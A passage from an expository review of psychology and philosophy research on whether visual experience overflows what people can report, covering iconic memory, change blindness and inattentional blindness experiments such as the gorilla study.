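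About two thirds of people said they sometimes saw a letter in detail but failed to report it. Those who gave a number said they saw 5.3 letters in detail on average, about one more than they reported. Of the 33 people who described these unreported letters, 26 explained that they had read the letter and then forgotten it, often while memorising others. They had access to it at least for a moment, so these cases aren't clear examples of overflow. Nine of the 33 said they had seen a letter in detail but hadn't had time to work out which one it was, which is closer to what Block has in mind.

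In the second study, the rerun of Landman's experiment, people described their experience after every trial. Depending on the condition, they said they had seen all the rectangles in detail on 2% to 15% of trials, and all of them but not necessarily in detail on 56% to 70%. They put the number they saw in detail at between four and five, regardless of when the cue appeared.

Participants' performance depended on the cue. When it appeared during the blank, they could use the orientation of more rectangles than they said they had seen in detail. The generic account predicts this, because on that account the cue lets people use information that wasn't in their experience. Block could reply that people experience more detail than they say they do.

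A defender of overflow could also object that untrained people describe their experience badly. People who have just tried to report letters may take "saw in detail" to mean "could report". Cova and colleagues reply that they don't need the descriptions to be accurate. Block argued that overflow fits what observers say, but most of these observers didn't describe their experience that way. If he now thinks these observers are mistaken, he has to explain their illusion, as he asked his opponents to do.

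This seems right to me as far as Block's argument goes, but it leaves open whether overflow happens and whether everyone's experience is alike. A few people consistently said they saw every rectangle in detail, and Cova and colleagues suggest that Block may be one of them.

### The colours of the unattended rows

Letters are hard to test because people have to name them, so Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014), in *We See More Than We Can Report*, tested colour instead. They flashed 24 coloured letters in four rows for 300 milliseconds. The colours in each row either ranged widely, from blue to red, or were similar, such as shades of blue. A cue before the array showed observers which row to attend to. Observers reported a letter from that row and then judged how varied the colours were in the other rows. They could do this without getting any worse at reporting the letter.

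Supporters of overflow argue that nobody could judge how varied the colours were without having experienced the individual colours. If so, observers experienced the colours of perhaps 18 letters while their attention and working memory were occupied by another row. In another experiment, observers said whether they had seen the colours well, partially or not at all. Those who said "not at all" judged the variety at chance, and the others did better, so the judgements seem to have depended on something observers consciously saw.

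Ward, Bear and Scholl (2016) objected that observers might experience the variety of colours without experiencing each colour. According to Cova and colleagues, Ward's team ran a similar experiment but gave observers four descriptions to choose from. One was of clearly sensing that the letters were coloured without clearly seeing each letter's colour. Observers very rarely said they had clearly seen the individual colours. The experimenters also changed the colours of individual letters during the task while keeping the variety the same, and observers didn't notice until they were told afterwards.

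The choices are better evidence than the missed change, because people could have seen both colours and failed to compare them. The choices suggest that observers experienced something like a summary statistic. The visual system must still have registered the individual colours to work out how varied they were, but that doesn't show that observers consciously experienced each one.

### Do people know what is in iconic memory?

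If people experience everything in iconic memory, they should be able to tell when they have the information they need and when they are guessing. Their confidence should therefore track whether they are right as well as it does for working memory. Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2014) found that it did, and defenders of rich experience took this as evidence that people can introspect on iconic memory as well as on working memory.

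The philosopher Ian Phillips objected, in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, that Vandenbroucke and colleagues could measure confidence only for items that a cue had already picked out, and everyone agrees that people have access to those. Concluding that people are equally aware of uncued items assumes what the experiment was meant to show.

Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, removed the cue. This was a registered report, so they fixed the design and analysis, and a journal reviewed them, before the results were in. They showed people a ring of coloured letters for 250 milliseconds. One letter appeared in the centre of the screen either a quarter of a second later, to test iconic memory, or eight seconds later, to test working memory. People clicked where it had been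 in the ring and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Nothing pointed to a location, so they had to rely on whatever they had kept of the whole ring.

Confidence tends to track accuracy better when a task is easier, so Comay and colleagues had to make the two conditions equally hard. They added a letter to the ring after each correct answer and removed one after each wrong answer, separately for each condition. The 101 people in the final sample were right 50% of the time in the iconic condition and 49% of the time in the working memory condition.

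As expected, people could cope with more letters in the iconic condition, but their confidence tracked their accuracy better in the working memory condition. The measure of tracking was roughly how often a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is no guide to accuracy and 1 means that it is a perfect guide. The average difference between conditions was small, at around 0.03 on this scale. That is a little under half the standard deviation of the difference across people (d = 0.47). If the differences follow a normal curve, about two people in three had better insight in the working memory condition.

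People were less able to tell whether they were right when they were using the larger store, which counts against the rich view. But their confidence in the iconic condition still tracked accuracy better than chance, so they seem to have been aware of some of what was in that store. The result therefore doesn't support the strictest thin view either.

The result also fits poorly with subjective inflation. Comay and colleagues had predicted that people would be more confident in the iconic condition, because they could give each letter less attention and the signals would be noisier, but people were less confident. A later analysis suggested that they were more confident in that condition when they were wrong, but this effect disappeared in a statistical model that fitted the data better. That model still showed a smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers in the iconic condition,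 which is much the same as the main finding. Comay and colleagues warn that locating a particular letter requires fine detail, and that inflation may occur mainly in tasks that suit peripheral vision.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that people waited longer in one condition than in the other. Eight seconds gives people time to think about what they saw and to forget some of it, so they might have had a rich experience in both conditions and judged it more accurately after reflection. Comay and colleagues accept that their data can't exclude this, but they point to Vandenbroucke's second experiment, in which people had to identify an item and not just detect a change. On their reading, iconic memory again held more items and people had less insight into it, and the length of the delay can't explain that. The equal insight that Vandenbroucke and colleagues reported seems to hold mainly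 for detecting changes, which people may do from a hunch or a hint of movement.

Supporters of overflow could still say that people experience things they can't judge their confidence about. No experiment on confidence could disprove this, but it also means that confidence can't be evidence for their view, although some of them have used it that way.

### Low bandwidth or narrow questions?

Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, tried to explain how experience can seem so rich when people can perceive and remember so little at any moment. They argue that people see a few items in detail, along with summary statistics of everything else. They cite an experiment in which people compared pairs of arrays of 25 coloured dots. People did as well as if they had seen four or five of the dots when the two arrays had the same overall statistics, and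 almost all of them when the statistics differed. Rosenholtz (2017), in *What Modern Vision Science Reveals About the Awareness Puzzle*, also appeals to summary statistics, but adds that limits on decision-making explain some of people's failures.

Haun, Tononi, Koch and Tsuchiya (2017) think experience is rich and the experiments hide its richness. Observers in Sperling's experiment can report only letters because the experimenter asks only about letters. If asked, they could also say that the marks were black, still and arranged in rows and columns on a bright background, and they could rule out having seen a great many other things, such as a dog. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of methods for measuring experience, similarly criticizes how few answers experimenters usually allow.

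They also doubt that the alternative makes sense. In their reply to commentators on The Brains Blog, they ask what it would be like to see three or four actual discs along with a statistical feeling that there are other discs without definite colours, and they call this "literally inconceivable". But it is less strange than they suggest. The most common answer in Cova's second study was "All the rectangles, but not necessarily their details", and none of the participants seems to have found that answer hard to understand.

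Giron, Lau and Knotts say in their commentary that the longer description of Sperling's array is itself a summary. A person could say that there were black marks in rows and columns without having seen any letter in detail, so Haun and colleagues need to say where a summary ends and rich experience begins. Phillips asks what experience is supposed to be rich compared with, and points out that it could be rich without overflowing access. Haun and colleagues argue from what people could report if asked, which suggests they mean experience that is both rich and accessible. If so, they disagree with Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher about how much people have access to, and don't need Block's third premise.

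Nico Orlandi, another commentator, notes that people still miss large changes when experimenters let them report anything they notice, so narrow questions can't be the whole explanation. Haun and colleagues agree that experience has limits, some of them surprisingly narrow. Haun and Tononi returned to the subject in 2025 with *The unfathomable richness of seeing*.

### Hundreds of questions about one picture

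Researchers can test the complaint about narrow questions by asking many more of them. In *Establishing a Massive-Report Paradigm to Reveal the Richness of Consciousness*, Tsuchiya, Walter and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs for 133 milliseconds and then asked more than 640 questions, each about whether a particular word described something in the picture. They concluded that people's reports of their experience could be "at least 35 times richer" than in traditional experiments.

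That figure is hard to interpret because the answers aren't independent. Someone who has noticed only that the picture shows a beach can correctly say yes to "sand", "sea" and "sky" and no to "oven", "desk" and "snow". They might get hundreds of answers right from that one fact.

The experiments in *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* used pieces of pictures instead of words. People saw a scene for 133 milliseconds, followed by scrambled images meant to wipe out iconic memory. They then saw small patches, some from the scene and others from unrelated photographs, and said whether each had been part of the scene and how sure they were. Fifteen people in a laboratory judged 20 or 21 patches per scene, and 240 people online judged six.

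People were good at this. The laboratory group scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even for patches at the edge of the scene, the two groups scored 0.79 and 0.88. People were also more confident when they were right. They did no worse on the later patches than on the first six, which suggests that they weren't relying on the four or so items that fit in working memory.

The researchers also tested finer detail. Each scene showed a person doing something with an object, and had a twin in which a different object took its place. In one pair, a girl wore headphones in one picture and doughnuts in the other. People who had seen one version had to tell its object from the object in the other version. Here they did much worse:

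| Scene that people saw | Laboratory (15 people) | Online (240 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Out-of-place object | 0.55 | 0.56 |

For 66 of the 136 pairs in the online study, people's answers about the right object and the wrong one did not reliably differ, whichever version they had seen. People did better with larger objects.

The high scores for unrelated patches show that a glance gives people much more information than four items, but not that they saw the scene in detail. Someone who glimpsed a kitchen needs only a general idea of the scene to reject a patch of sand. The researchers reply that the patches were too small to show the layout of a whole scene, so people must have compared local visual features. This may be true of some patches. But when a general idea of the scene was no help, as with the doughnuts, people could barely tell what they had seen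 from what they hadn't.

### Five words about a picture

Another method is to let people report whatever they like. In *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image?*, Chuyin, Koh and colleagues (2024) recruited 670 people online and analysed the answers of 600. The study used 420 pictures, nearly all natural scenes, and people had no warning of what they would see. Each picture appeared for 67, 133 or 267 milliseconds, followed by scrambled images. People then typed up to five words about it and rated their confidence in each word.

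There was no list of correct answers, so the researchers scored each word by how specific it was to its picture. A word scores close to 1 if several people use it for one picture and hardly anyone uses it for the others. It scores about 0.5 if people use it equally often for all the pictures. Five of the nine other people who saw one photograph for 67 milliseconds used "eiffel-tower", and nobody used it for any other picture. "Grass" scored 0.84 for the same photograph.

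The average score across more than 9,000 words was 0.90. One picture was an array of letters like Sperling's, and people who had no reason to expect one spontaneously typed letters that were in it. Chuyin and colleagues conclude that even at 67 milliseconds people consciously see specific details, not just the general character of a scene. People were also more confident about words with higher scores, though the correlation was weak, at 0.19 overall and 0.16 for the shortest views.

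Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, tested whether the score measures how rich people's experience is. If it does, it should fall when the picture gives people less to experience. They ran the experiment with original, blurred and black-and-white pictures, using more than 200 people for each, and then repeated it with a preregistered plan.

Removing colour didn't lower the score in either study. Blurring made no difference in the first study and lowered the score slightly in the second, from 0.964 to 0.950. But when other people rated the richness of their experience of the pictures from 0 to 1, the blurred ones averaged 0.25 and the sharp ones 0.50.

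The score did depend on the English language, since rare words scored higher than common ones, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.47 in absolute value. None of the six experiments found that people were more confident about high-scoring words, and neither did a seventh that used the original instructions exactly. The score also depends on which other pictures are in the set. If every picture showed the Eiffel Tower from a different angle, "eiffel-tower" would score badly, even though people's experience of each picture would be just as rich.

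Between 24% and 30% of the words didn't describe anything in the picture. Many of these were comments such as "cute", but 4% to 7% of all the words named things that would have suited the scene but weren't there, such as a horse or a book. People may have taken in the general character of the scene and guessed what it contained. When they guessed right, the word would have counted as a detail they saw, which would be a version of the stimulus error.

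People may also have had an experience of seeing a horse, even though the picture didn't contain one, and so described their experience correctly. Hirschhorn and Mudrik think this is less likely because people were less confident about words for absent things than about words for things in the picture. But this difference doesn't settle the question, since a person could have a faint or uncertain experience of a horse.

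They also see a general problem with using words to show that experience overflows thought. If people experience more than they can think about or put into words, their words can't show how much more. Drawings might come closer, but people draw partly from what they know about how things look.

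## Changes that people fail to see

Sperling's letters and the photographs in later experiments disappeared within half a second, so people had little time to take them in. In experiments on change blindness, the failure to detect a large change between two views, people can look at a picture for up to a minute, knowing that something in it keeps changing, and still have trouble finding the change.

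*Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) traces the subject partly to informal observations by film makers and editors. A coffee cup on the table in one shot is often missing from the next, and audiences tend not to mind.

### Hiding the motion

For *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) made two versions of each of 48 colour photographs of real scenes. In the altered version, an object vanished, changed colour or moved by a few degrees. Observers saw the original for 240 milliseconds, a grey blank for 80, the original again and another blank. Then they saw the altered version twice in the same way, and the cycle repeated. They pressed a key when they saw the change and had to describe it, which stopped them from guessing.

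Beforehand, five other people had briefly described each scene. The researchers counted an object as of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it and as marginal if none did. Observers took 4.7 seconds on average to find changes to central objects and 10.9 seconds to find changes to marginal ones, even though the marginal changes covered a larger area. Some observers took 50 seconds. People took 2.6 seconds to find that a helicopter had shifted position in one picture, but 10.4 seconds to find that a railing behind some people had shifted about as far in another.

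Without the blanks, people found the changes in 0.9 seconds, and it no longer mattered whether the object was central or marginal.

The blank matters because a change in an otherwise still scene normally produces a motion signal in one place, which draws attention there. When the whole picture disappears and comes back, it produces motion signals everywhere, and the one from the change is lost among them. People then have to search the scene object by object, starting with whatever interests them most. Eye movements blur the image on the retina and hide the motion signal in the same way, so changes made during them are also hard to see. Very gradual changes can go unnoticed without any interruption, since they don't seem to produce a signal strong enough to draw attention.

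Rensink and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that 240 milliseconds is too short to commit a picture to memory, but people were hardly any faster when each version stayed on the screen for 560 milliseconds without a break. The other was that flicker makes things hard to see, but people found the change much sooner when a word on the screen named the object in advance. If the word was always reliable, they found marginal changes about as fast as central ones.

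Each experiment had only ten observers, but the effect isn't fragile. In *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness*, Le Moan and Pedersen (2019) tested 66 people on up to 100 cartoon scenes in which a single object changed colour. For many scenes, the typical time to find the change was over 36 seconds. They take change blindness to illustrate that "we see much less than we think we do". That inference is common, but the detection times alone aren't enough to support it.

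### A different man behind the door

Photographs are a poor substitute for ordinary life, so in 1998 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin tested on a university campus whether people also miss changes in real encounters. A man with a map asked a pedestrian for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them. The man grabbed the back of the door and left with it, while the carrier he replaced stayed behind, took out an identical map and continued the conversation. The two men wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 centimetres and had clearly different voices.

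Seven of the 15 pedestrians reported the swap when the experimenter asked about it afterwards. Most of the 15 had noticed that the people carrying the door were rude.

All seven who noticed the swap were roughly the same age as the experimenters, while those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look for individual features in members of their own group but see others only as members of a category. They dressed the same two men as construction workers and repeated the experiment with 12 students, from the age group that had always noticed before. This time four noticed and five did not. The other three said nothing until the experimenter asked directly, then claimed to have noticed but couldn't describe any difference between the men. One student explained that she had seen only a construction worker.

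This is the best-known result in the field, but it is weaker evidence than the flicker experiments about how much people experience. The pedestrians were looking at the man and talking to him, so even on the thin view they experienced him. They failed to register him in enough detail, or for long enough, to tell him from the man who replaced him. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change blindness*, conclude that attention may be necessary but not sufficient for detecting a change.

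### What has to go right

To notice that something has changed, a person has to do four things:

1. take in the relevant feature of the first view
2. keep it through the interruption
3. take in the corresponding feature of the second view
4. compare the two.

A failure at any step leads the person to report no change, but failures at different steps imply different things about experience.

| What went wrong | What it suggests about experience |
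|---|---|
| The person never took in the first feature | Experience of the first view may have lacked it |
| The person took it in and lost it | Nothing, since people forget things that they have experienced |
| The person never took in the second feature | Experience of the second view may have lacked it |
| The person had both features and didn't compare them | Nothing, since both may have been in experience |

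Only the first and third rows support the thin view, and then only if "never took in" means more than "didn't attend closely enough to remember". Rensink and colleagues placed the main failure at the second step. They proposed that unless viewers attend to an object, whatever appears next in the same place overwrites it in visual memory. If so, viewers could have experienced the railing throughout, first in one position and then in the other, and still have failed to see it move. Rensink (2000) later distinguished seeing a change, which requires memory and comparison, from seeing what is present, which does not.

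The second step does not need a long interruption. The iconic memory that Sperling studied lasts well beyond an 80-millisecond blank, so people could in principle have compared the two pictures directly if the second had not replaced the first. Because they couldn't, Rensink and colleagues think the new picture wipes out the old one.

Ward (2018) argues in *Downgraded phenomenology* that missed changes count against rich awareness once experimenters have ruled out failures of memory and comparison, but the flicker method doesn't rule them out.

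### The basketball

Simons, Levin and others looked for cases in which people who missed a change still remembered what they had seen before it. In one study, an experimenter holding a red-and-white striped basketball asked a pedestrian the way to the gymnasium. While they talked, a group of people walked past and took the ball. Most pedestrians reported no change. When the experimenter asked more pointedly what he had been carrying, most remembered a basketball and could describe its unusual colouring.

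The experiment is one of three in *Evidence for preserved representations in change blindness* (Simons, 2002). According to Simons, people seem to "discover" the memory only when asked. A pedestrian who can say that the ball was striped red and white very probably saw it that way, so failing to mention its disappearance is not evidence that the pedestrian's experience was thin. The result also shows how much people's reports depend on the question, which is what Haun and his colleagues complained about in Sperling's experiments.

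The pedestrians had kept the first view, but nobody tested whether they had also kept the second, of the man without the ball. Another experiment tested memory for both views on the same trial. Sixteen people saw four, six or eight line drawings for a second, then a blank for about a third of a second, then the drawings again, usually with one replaced. They then picked which drawing in each pair had been there and said whether they had noticed a change.

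Participants reported 66% of the changes, and also reported a change on 19% of the trials without one. In signal detection terms, those averages give a criterion of about +0.24, which means participants were mildly cautious about reporting a change, even though the experimenters had encouraged them to say yes if they had any idea where a change had been. They may therefore have half seen some of the changes they "missed".

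When people missed a change, they still picked the original drawing over a new one 57% of the time, and the replacement over a new one 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If lucky guesses are as common as wrong ones, then 43% of answers about the original were wrong guesses and another 43% were lucky, so people remembered the original on the remaining 14% of missed trials. The same calculation gives 47% for the replacement.

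Participants got both questions right on 43.0% of the trials where they missed the change. If nobody could keep more than one of the two drawings in memory, the figure could be at most 40.6%. The 2.4-point difference understates how often people remembered both, because lucky guesses would already produce many correct pairs. On these assumptions, the share of trials with both drawings in memory is four times the difference, or nearly one missed trial in ten. In a second experiment, which asked only about the changed object, the estimate is about one in six.

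So people can have all the information they need to detect a change and still miss it, but this isn't the usual reason for missing one. On most of the missed trials, they had no usable memory of the original drawing, and the test can't be used to tell whether they had lost it or had never taken it in. The argument about experience depends on that difference. Studies that tested people with a single unexpected change have also given mixed results. In one, viewers who missed a change in a film could pick the earlier object from a line-up of photographs as well as viewers who had noticed the change. Another, in a real-world setting, found no such memory in people who had missed the change.

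### How well people expect to do

None of this is direct evidence that people overestimate anything, since that requires asking them what they expect. Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons did so in 2000, using changes from the earlier films and the conversation experiment. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that the people questioned put their chance of noticing at 83%, while the actual rate among observers was 11%.

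Psychologists call this overestimate "change blindness blindness". People still predicted that they would notice changes when told that more than an hour would pass between the two views, and when they saw the change in a video instead of still pictures. Fewer than 15% mentioned memory in their explanations. Some said that changes would "just pop out", and many thought they would notice a change without attending to the object.

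Beck and colleagues studied what people overlook when they predict how well they will notice changes. Students saw a picture of a room with 4 to 11 objects for two seconds, a blank for a fifth of a second, and then the same room with one object replaced. Some knew to look for changes, while others were searching for a pair of glasses and did not expect to be asked about changes. The second group did worse, especially with many objects. Other students, who only predicted how they would do, expected no difference between the two situations, however many objects the room held. Their predictions became less inaccurate when the experimenters stressed how the two tasks differed.

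Part of the overestimate may come from how the question is asked. In Beck's version, a sentence told the students what would change, for example that the clock would turn into a picture, and an arrow marked the spot. They watched the clock change while attending to it, and then had to imagine that they had been attending to something else. This resembles the refrigerator-light error, because asking about a detail draws attention to it and so makes it easy to see.

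### An error about experience or about a skill?

People who predict that they would notice a change are predicting their performance on a task. As with the playing card at the edge of vision, they can be wrong about their performance without being wrong about their experience. A person might experience every object in a room and still be very bad at noticing when one goes missing, because noticing also depends on memory and comparison.

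Still, the two beliefs may be connected. Rensink and colleagues present them together as their starting point, saying that people looking at a scene feel that they see it all in great detail and would immediately notice any change. The belief about noticing could come from the belief about seeing, since people who think they have the whole scene in view would expect to notice if part of it changed.

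People's predictions for an hour's delay were still too high, which is hard to explain if they expected to notice changes because the scene seemed fully present in their experience. Nobody supposes that they go on experiencing a scene for an hour after leaving it, so the delay should have brought their predictions down towards the truth. The overestimate looks more like a general ignorance of how much noticing depends on attention and memory. Levin and his colleagues concluded from the delays and the videos that it doesn't come from misjudging what it is like to see a change.

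*Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* similarly attributes people's surprise at things they missed to an inflated view of their perceptual skills and false beliefs about their mental representations. Someone may be very wrong about what their mind stores and still describe their experience accurately.

### The "grand illusion"

Philosophers and psychologists argued over what change blindness shows in a 2002 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which Noë edited and which also came out as a book, *Is the Visual World a Grand Illusion?*

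*The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion* quotes O'Regan, one of the inventors of the flicker method, who wrote in 1992 that the "richness and presence are actually an illusion". On his account, people have the impression of a rich visual world because whenever they wonder even faintly about some part of it, their eyes supply the answer at once. The psychologist Susan Blackmore and three colleagues studied the same question in 1995 by testing people's memory for scenes across eye movements. Her contribution to the 2002 volume went further and denied that there is a stream of consciousness at all.

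*Perception, Attention and the Grand Illusion*, which O'Regan and Noë wrote together in 2000, sets out the reasoning behind the claim:

1. It seems to people that they are aware of a densely detailed, stable environment, and not only of what they attend to.
2. People perceive only what they attend to.
3. They don't attend to all the detail, at least not all at once.
4. So their sense of being aware of all of it is mistaken.

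Change blindness is supposed to support the second premise, but the flicker experiments show at most that people have to attend to something to see it *change*. This is weaker than the premise, so the argument would fail even if the first premise were true.

Noë's main objection is to the first premise. In *Précis of Action In Perception*, he agrees that a scene seems full of detail, but denies that it seems to people that they see all of it. He compares the detail to the back of a tomato. Someone looking at a tomato has a sense of a whole, solid object with another side, but doesn't take themselves to be seeing that side. In the same way, the far corner of a room is present to someone as something they can look at. This isn't an illusion, because if they look, they'll find the detail there. Siewert (2002), in *Is visual experience rich or poor?*, defends ordinary perceivers along similar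 lines.

Noë, Pessoa and Thompson had also argued, in *Beyond the grand illusion* (2000), that the experiments undermine the theory that the brain builds a detailed internal model of the scene from the image on the retina, but not the experience of seeing. Even if change blindness shows that no such model exists, people may still perceive the detailed scene, just as a reader can see a page without having a copy of it in their head.

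Much of the dispute is therefore about what ordinary people believe, and philosophers have supplied most of the answers. In *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, Clark (2002) introduces the impression of a rich stream of detail with the phrase "or so it seems to some theorists". *Seeing can be misbelieving* (2003), a review of the volume in Times Higher Education, treats with similar caution the claim that many people believe their experience to be complete. In another review, *Is the Visual World a Grand Illusion?*, Anderson suggests a test in which you study a loved one's face for as long as you like, close your eyes, and see whether you can report its fine details by examining the picture in your head. Probably few people would expect to do well. If so, most people don't think they have a snapshot, at least when the question is put that way.

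### Testing Noë's reply

The predictions Levin collected are some of the only evidence in the dispute that comes from ordinary perceivers, and they seem to count against Noë's view. If people believed only that the detail is there to be looked at, they should expect to miss changes in whatever they weren't looking at, and say that noticing depends on where their eyes were. Instead they put their chance of noticing at 83%, and many said they wouldn't need to attend to the object.

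Noë could reply that someone with his modest belief could reasonably say this. In everyday life changes do attract attention. People found the changes in Rensink's photographs in under a second when there was no blank to hide the motion, and someone who has lived for years without such blanks has good reason to expect to notice changes. On this account people rely on changes to catch their attention, which doesn't require a picture of the world in the head. Their mistake is to expect the same when a film cuts or a passing door blocks their view.

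The reply explains most of the predictions, but not those about an hour's delay. After an hour, no motion signal connects the two views, and people can no longer look at the details of the earlier scene. They can notice the change only if they remember how things were. People who expect to notice it must be assuming, at least implicitly, that they remember much of what they see. To that extent, Blackmore and O'Regan are right that people think they have a fuller record of the scene than they do.

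But a record meant to last an hour is a memory. Someone who overrates their memory for a waiting room would make the same prediction whether they had seen the whole room while they sat there or only a magazine and a vague blur of chairs.

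## Objects that people fail to notice

People who miss a change may have experienced both views and failed to compare them. A failure to compare can't explain inattentional blindness, the failure to report a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. People in these experiments have nothing to compare and only have to say whether they noticed anything.

### The cross and the gorilla

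Mack and Rock showed people a cross for a fraction of a second and asked which of its arms was longer. After a few trials, an extra object appeared with the cross, and the experimenters asked whether people had seen anything else. On one further trial, people judged the cross knowing that something else might appear, and on another they ignored the cross and looked for the extra object. They typically saw it on both trials, so it was easy to see once they had a reason to look. Mack and Rock concluded that people do not experience what they do not attend to.

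*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports that about 25% of people missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object appeared slightly to one side. About 75% missed it when the cross was to one side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking. People usually noticed a smiley face or their own name, but not their name with one letter changed. The visual system must therefore have read the word before people attended to it. Defenders of the thin view can accept this if the reading was unconscious and drew attention to the name.

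The psychologist Ulric Neisser and his colleagues had found the same effect with films in the 1970s. They overlaid films of ball games and asked people to press a key at every pass by one team. A woman with an open umbrella then walked across the screen for about four seconds. Only six of 28 viewers reported her, although people who watched without a task always did. But the overlaid players were partly transparent, and many psychologists suspected that the film's odd look explained the result.

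Simons and Christopher Chabris made new films in which three people in white and three in black moved around passing basketballs. In some films the players were transparent, and in others one camera filmed everyone together. Each viewer counted one team's passes, and those with the harder task counted bounced and thrown passes separately. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the players. The viewers then wrote down their counts and answered four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

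Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46% missed the event. The rate varied a good deal with the film and the task.

| | Missed the event |
|---|---|
| Transparent players | 58% |
| Everyone filmed together | 33% |
| Harder counting task | 55% |
| Easier counting task | 36% |
| Gorilla, viewer counting the white team's passes | 73% |
| Gorilla, viewer counting the black team's passes | 42% |

The gorilla suit was black, so people following the black team were more likely to notice it. Its position mattered less, because the gorilla crossed the path of the ball more than once and viewers must have been attending to the places it passed through. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons says that some people looked right at it without seeing it.

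In the most famous version, the gorilla stops in the middle, faces the camera and thumps her chest. She is on screen for nine seconds. Noba's *Failures of Awareness* reports that half of the viewers counting the white team's passes missed her. That figure comes from an extra condition with only 12 viewers, but other researchers have since found the effect in many laboratory and everyday settings.

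### From the gorilla to the thin view

The usual interpretation is that people who say they didn't notice the gorilla did not experience it. The gorilla was large and in plain view, and people who weren't counting would have seen it. On this interpretation, they lacked only attention, so experience must require attention. If that holds for everything people don't attend to, the thin view is right, and the commuter who was thinking about her boss did not experience the road.

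Even if the rest of the argument is right, it is doubtful that the gorilla result generalizes to everything people aren't attending to. Viewers counting the white team's passes were trying to ignore the black team, and Simons and Chabris suggest that deliberately ignoring one thing may suppress perception of other unattended things too. That suppression may not occur in everyday cases such as the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes, which people don't normally try to ignore.

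The rest of the argument depends on "no" meaning "I had no experience of it", but viewers may say "no" for other reasons. A viewer may have seen the gorilla and forgotten it at once, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe called inattentional amnesia. A viewer may have seen a dark figure moving among other dark figures without recognising it as anything new, which Simons has called inattentional agnosia. Or a viewer may have had some impression of an extra figure but said no because they weren't sure, or didn't think it was worth mentioning. In each case the viewer experienced something they did not attend to, contrary to the strict thin view.

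### Did people see it and forget?

If viewers fail to report the event because they forget it, they should report it more often when asked sooner. In 1983 Robert Becklen and Daniel Cervone stopped the umbrella film at different points. When it ran to the end, 35% of viewers reported the woman, compared with 33% when it stopped just after she left and only 7% when it stopped while she was halfway across. Yet she was in the last image this third group saw, and they could describe where the players were.

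When asked directly, most of the pedestrians who had failed to mention the missing basketball remembered it, but none of the 88 people who missed the gorilla or the umbrella woman remembered seeing the figure. Several refused to believe it had been there until they saw the film again. Simons and Chabris argue that people who had seen a gorilla and forgotten it would not have been so surprised. This argument is weak, because someone who had completely forgotten it would be surprised too. Simons and Chabris concede that someone who favors the forgetting explanation can always say the question came too late.

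Ward argues that experimenters can rule out forgetting by having people respond while the object is still there. But people who are told to report unexpected objects start to expect them, and then notice them. In 2015 Ward and the psychologist Brian Scholl got around this by giving people an expectation that was too specific. Their volunteers watched black and white letters drift around a screen and counted how often the white Ls crossed the middle. On the fifth trial a dark red cross moved slowly across the display, and many people didn't report it.

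The experimenters then told everyone about the cross and asked them to press the space bar as soon as they saw anything unexpected. The red cross appeared on several more trials, so people came to expect it. On the final trial, half the volunteers saw the red cross again and half saw a blue letter E moving in the opposite direction. More people missed the E than missed the cross, though they were ready to press the space bar and had pressed it for earlier objects.

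This makes forgetting an unlikely explanation, because people could have pressed the key at any time while the E was on the screen. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations. To press the key, a person has to register the E as something new and be sure enough to interrupt the counting. Someone with a faint impression of something bluish among the letters might do neither.

Ward also argues that anyone who thinks people experienced the E must accept that the experience was useless. People couldn't use it to press the key, describe the E's colour or shape, or pick the E out of a line-up. Ward gives the example of a driver who hits a child who has run into the road. Either the driver failed to perceive her, or he saw her in rich detail, failed to store what he saw, and hit her anyway. Ward doubts that rich experience of the second kind is worth defending.

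The example is awkward for anyone who thinks people experience unattended things in full detail. But it leaves out the possibility that the driver had only a dim impression of something at the roadside. And even if an experience is useless to people, they may still have it. With enough participants, experimenters can test whether people who deny noticing an object can really make no use of it.

### Asking 25,000 people

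Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) did this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people, reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. The team included Phillips, the philosopher who objected to Vandenbroucke's conclusions about iconic memory.

They suspected that people were being cautious. Someone who half saw an extra object might not be sure it counted as "unusual", might worry about being asked to identify it, or might fear that reporting it would suggest they had neglected the counting. Asking several questions, as Simons and Chabris did, doesn't remove the problem, because each one still requires a yes or no, and people may not want to take back their first answer. The same objection applies to the four questions in the virtual-reality study of colour.

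The team therefore told people that there had been an extra object and asked them to guess something about it, such as which side it was on, even if they had just denied noticing anything. In three of the experiments, the team showed some people no extra object but still asked them the same questions. Their answers gave the false-alarm rate needed to separate sensitivity (d′) from the criterion.

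Each person could take part in only one critical trial, since the object is no longer unexpected once the experimenter has asked about it. The researchers therefore pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from one observer, a "super subject". Earlier studies had found signs that people know something about objects they deny noticing, but most of those studies were small, and a 2022 meta-analysis found that the effect disappeared after correcting for publication bias.

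In Experiment 1, people judged crosses as in Mack and Rock's task, and on the fourth trial a vertical red line appeared at one side of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 (28.6%) said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of them answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

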